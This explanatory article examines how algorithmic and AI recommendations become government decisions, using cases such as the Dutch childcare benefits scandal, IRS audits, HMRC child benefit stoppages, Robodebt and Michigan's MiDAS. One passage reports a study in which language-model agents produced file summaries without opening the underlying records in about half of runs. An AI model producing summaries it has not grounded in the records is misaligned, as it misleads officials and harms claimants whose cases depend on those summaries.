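# Government decisions made with AI and algorithms, and why officials find it hard to overrule them

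## How a recommendation becomes a government decision

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as whether a family gets food aid, how much tax a shopkeeper owes, or whether a person who has fled a war may stay. They now do much of this work with software that produces recommendations. A recommendation is any output that proposes how to handle a case, such as a flag, a score, a category, an amount of money or a draft text. Agencies generally say that an official makes the decision. According to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns*, a manager at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim. British ministries have said much the same about their tools for asylum, welfare and planning. The value of this assurance depends on what the official can do when a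 recommendation looks wrong.

### Four kinds of system

In the oldest systems, programmers write the conditions of a benefit into the software as fixed rules, which it applies to every application in the same way. Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which check whether people qualify for public benefits, are examples. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) call such systems hand-coded, because people write the rules instead of having the software learn them from data.

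Data matching joins or compares records that different bodies hold about the same person. When a child is born in the Netherlands, the municipality registers the birth and passes the data to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays child benefit. The bank's software prepares an application, and in standard cases the parents only have to check it. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found in *Automated Discretion* that Dutch agencies reused one another's data even where their definitions only roughly agreed, which is one way matching can go wrong.

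A risk score is a number used to rank cases by the estimated chance of something, such as fraud or error. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its formula comes from logistic regression, a statistical method that uses past cases to give each fact about a family a weight, then combines the weights into a probability. An auditor can read those weights, whereas even an expert can make little sense of the equivalent numbers in a neural network.

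The UK Home Office uses a language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

Many of the best-known failures involved simple rules and no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts using little more than averaging. Rystrøm and colleagues note that problems in the US benefit systems typically came from rules that programmers had coded wrongly. Scholars disagree about whether such systems count as AI.

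These older cases are still relevant to AI because the harm depended on whether anyone with the power to stop a wrong output checked the basis for it in time, not on how the software produced it. The older errors were easier to find in one respect, because a person with access to the code could have read the faulty rule. An official facing a neural network or a language model has less to go on. The comparison is limited, though, because a wrongly coded rule fails the same way every time, while a language model may drop a fact from one file and keep it in the next, so a check that catches coding errors may miss the language model's omissions.

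### One claim, from application to appeal

In a hypothetical case, Dana works irregular shifts in a warehouse and applies for housing benefit. The online form already contains her earnings, copied from tax records, but the figure for May is too high because her employer reported two months' pay together. Dana signs the form without noticing the error.

Software can influence a government decision by selecting which cases officials review. A risk score puts a claim near the top of a list, an official asks the claimant for bank statements, and her payment is delayed. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks welfare claims for review in this way, with staff making every decision that follows, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Selection doesn't determine whether a claimant is entitled to the money, but it can delay payments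 that are correct. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of the department's reviews find a payment error.

The software may also recommend an outcome. It compares Dana's income with the limit and shows an official the word "refuse". Three English councils are testing a similar prototype on applications for home extensions and loft conversions. It summarises the application and offers an initial assessment, which a planning officer must review and approve, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*.

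In other agencies the software makes the decision, and Dana would be refused without any official opening her file. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank issued 77% of its child-benefit decisions by computer alone in 2014, Zouridis and colleagues report, and the Dutch tax administration processes about 90% of the 11 million returns it receives each year the same way.

Someone then has to give reasons for the decision, and software can draft those too. FedScoop reports that the Veterans Affairs inspector general found 8,000 automated decisions or letters that omitted favourable findings and summarised the evidence incompletely. If Dana's letter says only that her income exceeds the limit, she may never find out about May.

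When someone appeals a decision, a person usually reviews the file afresh, but AI models are now used at this stage too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that UK immigration judges may use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise bundles of evidence and help write decisions, but are instructed not to use it for analysis. Winning an appeal doesn't always remove the original decision from the record. In the Dutch systems, staff who reversed a decision sometimes could not delete the old entry and could only attach a note to it. By then, other agencies might have used the entry in their own decisions.

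### Advisory and decisive use

The delegate is the official with the legal power to make a particular decision, and discretion is the freedom the law leaves that official to choose between outcomes in an individual case. In New South Wales, the head of the state's debt-collection agency, Revenue NSW, may in certain circumstances order a bank to hand over money that a person owes in fines, as Government News explains. The NSW Ombudsman, the state's complaints watchdog, found that the agency had handed this discretionary power to an automated system. Between 2016 and 2019 the agency used the system unlawfully and sometimes emptied vulnerable people's accounts, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*.

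A recommendation is advisory when an official weighs it with other evidence and is free to decide otherwise. It is decisive when it settles the outcome, either because the law or the software makes it binding or because officials almost never depart from it. An official who does depart from it overrides it. Officials may need to override a recommendation even where they have no discretion. The law sets Dana's income limit and nobody may waive it, but someone still has to judge whether the income figure for May is correct.

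A recommendation can become decisive when law or software removes the official's choice. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. A 1990 law replaced that individual judgement with fixed fines. In 2026, New Zealand's parliament passed a law allowing automated welfare decisions, according to the PSA (2026), the country's largest trade union and a critic of the law.

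Software can have the same effect without a new law. Examiners who decide US disability claims must use a program called eCAT, which sets the order of their questions and produces the official explanation of the result. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes how the Social Security Administration reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could no longer use one rule to direct a decision. The agency wanted to keep examiners from using the rule by accident, and it did not change the regulation. A court that later reads the file cannot tell from it that an option was missing.

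A recommendation can also become a decision in practice, when officials are able to overrule it but rarely do. Between 2014 and 2019 Polish job centres interviewed unemployed people at a computer, which scored each answer from 0 to 8 and sorted the person into a profile. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on the information society, the profile determined what help the person could apply for. Staff could in theory change the profile. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software recorded each change, and the official was expected to type in a justification. Disagreeing with the software therefore took more work than agreeing and left a record, though asking for reasons is a defensible way to keep officials honest.

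Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, may have the same effect. Psychologists have studied it in many experiments. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) adds that officials may lack the time, context or skills to judge the case, or may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. When officials rarely depart from a system's recommendations, it is hard to tell from outside whether they are deferring to it or the recommendations are nearly always right.

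### How discretion moved to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis, gives the standard account of these changes. It starts from the "street-level bureaucrat", a term the political scientist Michael Lipsky made famous in 1980 for officials who deal with citizens face to face and have real discretion in applying the rules. Lipsky argued that such officials make policy, because no set of rules covers every case. Bovens and Zouridis argue that computers moved some large agencies away from this kind of bureaucracy in two steps.

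| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Store data | Assess cases | Run the whole process |
| Human involvement in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Central staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion when applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

Dutch student grants were one of their two main cases. At first, officials knew many applicants personally and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing, but they could also be arbitrary. They gave women less because women could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for university too. In the mid-1960s officials began using computers to store data and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the categories became more rigid each year.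 By the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they "merely pressed a button", so the proposal was already in effect the decision. A 1986 law then laid down the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

The process still involved discretion. The designers of the grant system had to choose what a vague term in the statute meant, which exceptions to program and which databases to link, and those choices now applied to every student at once. For instance, they translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis warned that designers could make policy without answering to parliament for it, and that rigidly applying rules could itself be arbitrary because it ignores the circumstances of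 the case. Their remedies included hardship clauses, parliamentary review of the software and publication of the decision trees.

They limited the account to agencies that process masses of similar cases, and it fits best where the law is written as if/then rules. Later research partly contradicts it. Zouridis and colleagues cite work on inspectors who found ways to keep their discretion, and a study that concluded that front-line discretion had become hidden rather than moved elsewhere. They also identify data analysts as a new group with power over cases, because analysts decide which patterns mark a taxpayer as risky.

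Language-model agents carry out tasks over many steps with little instruction. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) argue that earlier automation moved discretion up to the designers, whereas an agent told to "have a look at the proposals" exercises discretion itself. They tested ten models, all weaker than today's best, in simulated public-service offices. When told to summarise the files, the models produced something in 86% of runs but opened the underlying records in only half.

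### Why agencies automate

The most obvious reason a recommendation becomes a decision is the volume of cases. Veterans Affairs had 600,000 claims pending in July 2026, and British tribunals faced 104,400 asylum appeals. In Michigan, an AI tool now checks food-aid payments before the state issues them. A state official told senators that the tool had made 17,500 checks in three months, more than a team could do in a year (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026).

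Governments also have financial reasons to use AI. Caseworkers in the Home Office pilot got through interview transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of about a third. American states have a stronger incentive, because those with food-aid error rates above 6% will have to pay part of a bill that the federal government used to cover. Michigan's rate was nearly 10%. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions on AI to find the errors, and calls the systems untested.

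The quality of decisions also matters, because two officials may treat the same facts differently, and the sewing rule shows what can influence unaided judgement. Green (2022) is otherwise critical in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, but accepts evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Green objects that the tools agencies use have often shown high error rates and bias against women, minorities and poor people, and that no fixed procedure can respond to circumstances its designers did not foresee.

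Keeping an official in the process may be worse than either full automation or a decision made without software if the official cannot or does not disagree with the recommendation. Bovens and Zouridis cite early Dutch research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported them fully. Most errors occurred when the software covered only part of the case, because officials relied on it too heavily.

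### Four questions about disagreement

Whether an official can disagree comes down to four questions:

- Does the official have the authority? The law must allow another outcome, or at least another finding of fact, and the software must let the official enter it.
- Does the official have the information? The Home Office's pilot summaries gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker with doubts had to search for the passage. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, and Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July. Of 203 summaries that the Home Office checked, 45 failed, according to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*.
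- Does the official have the time? Veterans Affairs has cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, and a senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees its technology says it punishes staff who miss production targets.
- Does the official have protection from blame? Someone who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the computer. Someone who overrides a correct one has only their own judgement to point to, and often a written record of having used it.

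## Selecting tax returns and benefit claims for fraud checks

Tax and benefit agencies receive far more returns and claims than their staff can review, so they must choose which to check. Agencies that use a model to choose usually say that it only selects cases. Whether that defence holds depends on how the model scores cases and on what happens to people after it flags them but before staff check their cases.

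### How a fraud score is built

To build a model, analysts start with cases that the agency has already investigated, each labelled with the investigator's conclusion, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". They then choose the features, the facts about a case that the model may use, such as the amount claimed or the number of children. The model learns which combinations of features went with the label "fraud" and gives each new claim a score. The agency sets a threshold, and staff check the claims that score above it. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes such a model at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). It scores people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age.

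The number of staff usually determines the threshold. If a team can check 6,000 claims a year, the agency sets the threshold so that about 6,000 claims score above it. If the agency hires more people, some claims that it wouldn't have checked last year become "high risk", although nothing about them has changed. The label describes how a claim ranks against other claims, and the chance that a "high risk" claim is fraudulent may be quite low.

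The labels have a weakness too, because an agency only has them for cases it chose to investigate. Suppose two districts each produce 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. An agency that distrusts the first district checks 900 claims there and 100 in the second, and finds 18 frauds in the first and 2 in the second. An analyst who compares the totals will think fraud is nine times as common in the first district. Dividing by the number of checks shows that the rates are equal, but the agency still has only two frauds from the second district to learn from, and would have none if it stopped checking there. A model trained on the totals would keep sending staff to the first district, and each fraud they found would seem to confirm its predictions.

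Agencies can limit this feedback by checking some cases at random. Random checks use staff time on people who have mostly done nothing wrong, but they show whether the targeting works. In 2023 the MP Jonathan Djanogly pointed out that the DWP's targeted reviews were finding incorrect claims 30% of the time, the same as random sampling, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP's fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*. Neil Couling, the official in charge, replied that AI could get a higher hit rate. The department has since told parliament that its advances model is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances, as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. The comparison is meaningful, though "high-risk" is a looser standard than proven fraud.

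### How often a flag is right

A model can be much better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 70% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, it will flag 1,400 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 4,900 | 6,300 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 93,100 | 93,700 |
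| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,300 claims the model flags, 1,400 (about 22%) are fraudulent. The other 4,900 are false positives, meaning honest claims flagged by mistake. They outnumber the correct flags because there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so even a small error rate among honest claims produces many errors. The model is still useful for directing checks. Officials who picked claims at random would find fraud in 2% of them, so a check on a flagged claim is about eleven times as likely to find fraud.

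The harm comes from how the agency acts on its flags. If staff treat every flag as a finding of fraud, they accuse the 4,900 honest people along with the 1,400 who committed fraud. Michigan's MiDAS system in effect did this with unemployment claims. A careful check prevents most wrongful accusations, but possibly not enough. If officials confirm every real fraud and clear 90% of the honest people, they still penalise 490 who did nothing wrong, about a quarter of everyone they penalise.

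An agency that stops payments before checking flagged claims temporarily harms all 4,900 honest claimants, even if its officials eventually decide every case correctly. If its staff can check 300 claims a week, they need 21 weeks to check them all, and an honest family at the end of the queue goes without the money for about five months. If the agency kept paying during the checks, that family would lose nothing, but the agency would also keep paying the 1,400 fraudulent claims in the meantime.

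### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The best-known disaster in this field happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. It pays in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and corrects the amount afterwards, so ordinary mistakes can leave parents owing money. In 2013 the broadcaster RTL reported that gangs had been bringing Bulgarians into the country to claim benefits, and politicians demanded tougher action against fraud.

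From that year the tax authority used a risk classification model trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave applicants a higher score if they were not Dutch citizens. The country's privacy regulator, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory. The tax authority needed to know whether a foreign parent was living in the country lawfully to decide if they qualified, but it could establish that without using nationality as a sign of risk.

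According to Amnesty, the official who received a high-scoring file got no explanation of the score. Without one, an official cannot check the specific point that raised the score and has to review the whole file. A year of childcare invoices and bank transfers is likely to have a gap somewhere.

Much of the harm began with a separate anti-fraud team, known as CAF, rather than with the model. CAF looked for childminding agencies it suspected of helping parents cheat, then took action against their customers as a group. In the CAF 11 case, the authority stopped the allowances of around 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. Many of the parents had a second nationality. The National Ombudsman criticised the families' treatment in 2017.

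A small discrepancy could ruin a family because of how the authority recovered money. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the allowance for the entire year. A parent who had received €12,000 and was €200 short on her own contribution could have to repay the whole allowance. The authority believed that the law required this, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed until October 2019, when it allowed smaller recoveries. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which made them ineligible for the normal repayment plans.

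In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020.

The model influenced which parents the authority examined and made it more likely to examine non-Dutch parents. It did not set the size of any debt or refuse anyone a repayment plan. If the recovery rule had been proportionate, a wrong flag would have meant some paperwork and perhaps a small bill for most families. The all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined the families in CAF 11 even without the model. The two together were worse than either alone, because biased selection determined who faced a rule that hardly anyone could fully satisfy. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry found fault with ministers, officials, parliament and the courts,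 and the government resigned the next month.

The privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. In April 2022 it fined the authority another €3.7 million for a blacklist called FSV, which listed more than 270,000 people as possible fraudsters, often without proper grounds. The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 in compensation. About 69,000 parents had applied by the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them, but many with larger losses were still waiting for an assessment.

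One response to the affair is to remove nationality and similar facts from the model, and American tax audits show how much that helps.

### Racial disparity in US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race (*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, 2023), so its selection software cannot use it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) examined whether audit rates still differed by race. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They compared audit rates across about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the tax year 2014, and tested their estimates against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

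Researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range is wide because they had to infer race, using one statistical estimator that tends to understate the gap and another that tends to overstate it.

Much of the difference arose because Black people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment through the tax system for workers on low incomes, were audited more often than other claimants. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used the results of random audits to simulate other ways of selecting returns. When they chose the returns with the most underreported tax, Black taxpayers no longer faced higher audit rates. The disparity tended to grow when they tried to avoid audits that found nothing, or looked for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. So the choice of what to look for could produce a racial gap even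 in a model that had no data on race.

The IRS had practical reasons for its choice. Federal law puts pressure on agencies to reduce improper payments, and this credit has a high error rate. Claims for it are also cheap to audit. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) explains that the IRS conducts most audits involving the credit by mail, while complicated returns may need an interview or a visit. An agency with fewer examiners who can do audits in person will tend to choose returns it can audit by mail, and the number of these examiners at the IRS fell by 25–40% between 2010 and 2019. The IRS uses in-person audits more for people with higher incomes.

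The IRS largely accepted the finding. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. That September the agency said it would substantially cut mail audits of the credit. It also announced that it was using AI to help choose 75 of the country's largest partnerships for audit, which extended the technology's use to much richer taxpayers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that the IRS had also begun using AI to choose returns for its research audits. Those audits are meant to measure noncompliance across all taxpayers. If a model picks the sample, the agency has to correct for how the model chose the returns. Otherwise, the feedback problem will also affect the data needed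 to detect it.

### HMRC and the missing payroll check

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, caused a similar problem in 2025 without using a risk score. It pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and some keep receiving it after moving abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the fullest account of how HMRC tried to find them.

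In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Both departments knew that a match proved little, because the data included people who had booked flights but never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Experienced staff therefore checked each claimant against payroll records and dropped 12% of the matches, mostly people who were clearly still working in Britain. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants while it made enquiries, and found 61% of them ineligible.

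The experienced staff were not available in time for the full rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. A workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff made that decision, and no senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme. By October HMRC had stopped the child benefit of 23,794 claimants. Those who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

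HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had automated none of these decisions, and that staff suspended the payments and weighed any evidence claimants sent in. That may well be accurate, but staff involvement protected few people because HMRC had removed the check most likely to show that a match was wrong. When HMRC brought back a simpler version in late October, that check alone cleared 5,327 claimants, more than a fifth of the total.

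News outlets reported that HMRC had wrongly stopped payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 parents. The number comes from John-Paul Marks, the head of HMRC, who told MPs that HMRC had resumed payments to that many parents by the end of December, as Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported. HMRC later found recording errors in its interim figures, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In a letter to MPs in September, Marks (2026) gave newer figures, up to 27 July 2026. About 14,400 claimants were eligible, about 9,300 (39%) were not, and around 100 cases were still open. Roughly six in ten of the families whose payments HMRC stopped were therefore entitled to them, a smaller share than the headlines suggested but still a majority.

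Even these figures are uncertain. According to Civil Service World, HMRC still had 5,600 open cases in December in which the claimant had not replied to its letters or calls, and it deemed those people to have left the country. The "ineligible" group therefore includes people who never answered, and at least a few of them may have moved house or felt unable to complete the form. The number of ineligible claimants has already fallen from 9,600 in March as people asked HMRC to reconsider. HMRC may also have wrongly cleared some claimants, because it let many confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. If HMRC ever trains a model on these cases, the training labels will contain both kinds of error.

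The match was far less accurate than average for people in Northern Ireland, who often fly out from one side of the Irish border and come back through the other, leaving no record of their return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible.

HMRC estimates that the exercise did save about £60 million, and the National Audit Office urged HMRC to keep trying new methods. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation. When it restarted the checks in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, excluded people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland, and gave claimants a month to reply before it stopped any payments. In almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed under the new rules, the claimant was ineligible.

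### Universal Credit reviews, and whether selection is a decision

The model the DWP is testing would choose cases for a much larger programme, the Targeted Case Reviews, which recheck whether people on Universal Credit are getting the right amount. In December 2024 a minister told parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to choose cases for review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). In November 2026 the department disclosed the trial and said that staff still decide each case, IBTimes UK reported.

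The Department for Work and Pensions takes the same position on its new power to have banks look for claimants who may have undeclared savings or may have stayed abroad too long. Its press release *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* opens with a warning to "benefits cheats", but also says that a flag from a bank "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing".

The defence has considerable merit. An agency has to choose its cases somehow, and choosing badly means troubling more honest people to find the same amount of fraud. HMRC made a similar argument before its rollout, saying that checking a small group was less of a burden than asking every family to prove its eligibility repeatedly. The worked example also supports the argument, provided that a flag leads only to a check and the check causes an honest person little trouble.

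Universal Credit checks are a greater burden on claimants, who have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes from years earlier, or risk losing the benefit. The department reviews more than a million awards a year, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab at the University of York, as reported in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. Only 21% of reviews find an error, so close to 800,000 a year would be of people whose payments were correct. An error is not necessarily fraud. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* points out that a review may show that the department has been paying someone too little. There is still little systematic evidence on how people experience the reviews. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study, and it is based on interviews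 with 22 claimants.

If the new model raises the 21% figure, the department could find the same errors while reviewing fewer people, which would be a clear gain for claimants. But a model can improve overall while doing badly for one group, as the travel data did in Northern Ireland. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and non-UK claimants. The Department for Work and Pensions' own assessment of its advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found "minimal concerns" of discrimination, but said that retraining could reduce the inconsistencies it had measured.

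Outsiders cannot yet check any of this. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved justified, and how the results differed between protected groups. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This does not rule out using a model to choose claims for review, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation. The distinction between selecting and deciding also discourages openness, because an agency that says its model decides nothing has little reason to publish how often the model is right. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes the chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee, Geoffrey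 Clifton-Brown, calling on departments to be open about where they use machine learning.

The defence is most convincing where nothing happens to the claimant until an official has looked at the case. The DWP used to put claims on hold when its fraud detector flagged them, but stopped doing this routinely after complaints from claimants and politicians, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. The official also needs to know what to look for. The department keeps some of the new model's criteria confidential so that fraudsters cannot adapt to them, which justifies withholding them from claimants but not from the staff who carry out the reviews. Without the criteria, those staff would be in much the same position as the Dutch officials with their unexplained scores.

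## Deciding benefits and debts automatically

When software produces a fraud score, an official decides what to do next. Some agencies instead let software issue the decision itself, such as a debt notice, a fraud penalty or the end of a payment. The decision then stands unless a person acts to stop it. Often that person is the claimant, who may not know how the software reached it.

### Robodebt

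Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used to recover welfare overpayments. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the department developed the scheme for the 2015 budget and pursued supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11.

Australian unemployment benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals from employers. The department's software compared the yearly total with the earnings a person had reported while claiming. If the two didn't match, it sent the person a request to confirm or correct the figures online. If the person didn't supply fortnightly figures, the software spread the yearly total evenly over the period of employment on the tax record. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and claimed back the difference.

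Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the next 13. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing, but the tax record shows the job as lasting all year. To keep the sums simple, assume the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
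|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit the software says she was due | None claimed | A$150 |

The software calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850, though she owes nothing. Both rows add up to her correct yearly income of A$26,000, but the software gets the timing wrong. Averaging can also hide part of a real debt. If she had claimed benefits while hiding earnings of A$2,000 a fortnight, and stopped claiming when the job ended, the software would have counted only half her earnings for the fortnights when she was claiming.

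Before the scheme, the department's data matching turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked riskiest and could ask employers for payroll records. From mid-2016 an online system took over most of this work, and the government expected it to issue up to 20,000 notices a week. Claimants, rather than the department, now had to prove what they had earned in a given fortnight, much as the Dutch parents had to document their share of the childcare bill. Some of the payslips they needed were older than the tax office asks people to keep. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended that the department warn people that it would average their income if they did not enter it themselves.

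In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal sent to cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, but the department left the firm's advice in draft. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) later recommended that departments finalise such advice within three months or record why they had not.

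Claimants who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that "numerous" first-tier tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and each settled only one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and keep averaging everyone else's income. The department conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a claimant, Deanna Amato.

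In 2021 the same court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. Nearly all of the resulting settlement, which news reports often value at A$1.8 billion or more, consisted of refunds and cancelled debts. The compensation came to A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

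The Commission put much of the blame on automation, finding that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). This is persuasive about the scale of the harm, since staff could never have raised so many debts by hand. But the scheme's first year was largely manual, and staff averaged incomes then too. Officials told to average incomes will produce the same false debts as the software, though more slowly.

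Besides putting people back into the process, the Commission recommended a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and a plain-language explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that agencies release their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. An outside expert with the averaging rule and one casual worker's payslips could have found the fault in an afternoon. The Commission also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted the Commission's 56 numbered recommendations, in full or in principle.

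### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan had already made a similar mistake, with heavier penalties. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to compare what claimants reported each week with the wages employers reported each quarter. MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would seem to have been earning while claiming.

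When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to the money. She had ten days to reply, but the questionnaire often went to an online account she had stopped using when her benefits ended. If she did not reply, or gave certain answers, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case.

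Fraud requires intent, and a difference between two wage records is weak evidence of intent. MiDAS in effect treated a failure to respond as proof of it. A person who received $1,000 too much through an honest mistake had to repay $1,000, but fraud added a penalty of up to $4,000, plus interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when it did so, after the 30-day appeal period had ended, so the later lawsuits focused on their rights to notice and a hearing.

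The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and began to review those already made. Of the first 22,427 cases in which MiDAS alone had found fraud, the agency reversed 20,965, or 93%. That is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the error rate for all unemployment claims, most of which never led to a fraud accusation. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake.

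In 2017 the agency finished a fuller review, which covered all the fraud findings from the period. It reversed 85% of about 40,000 fully automatic findings, and 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have prevented many false accusations, although the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways. Even so, their involvement gave little protection, since nearly half of the people they helped accuse had not committed fraud, as far as the agency could later establish.

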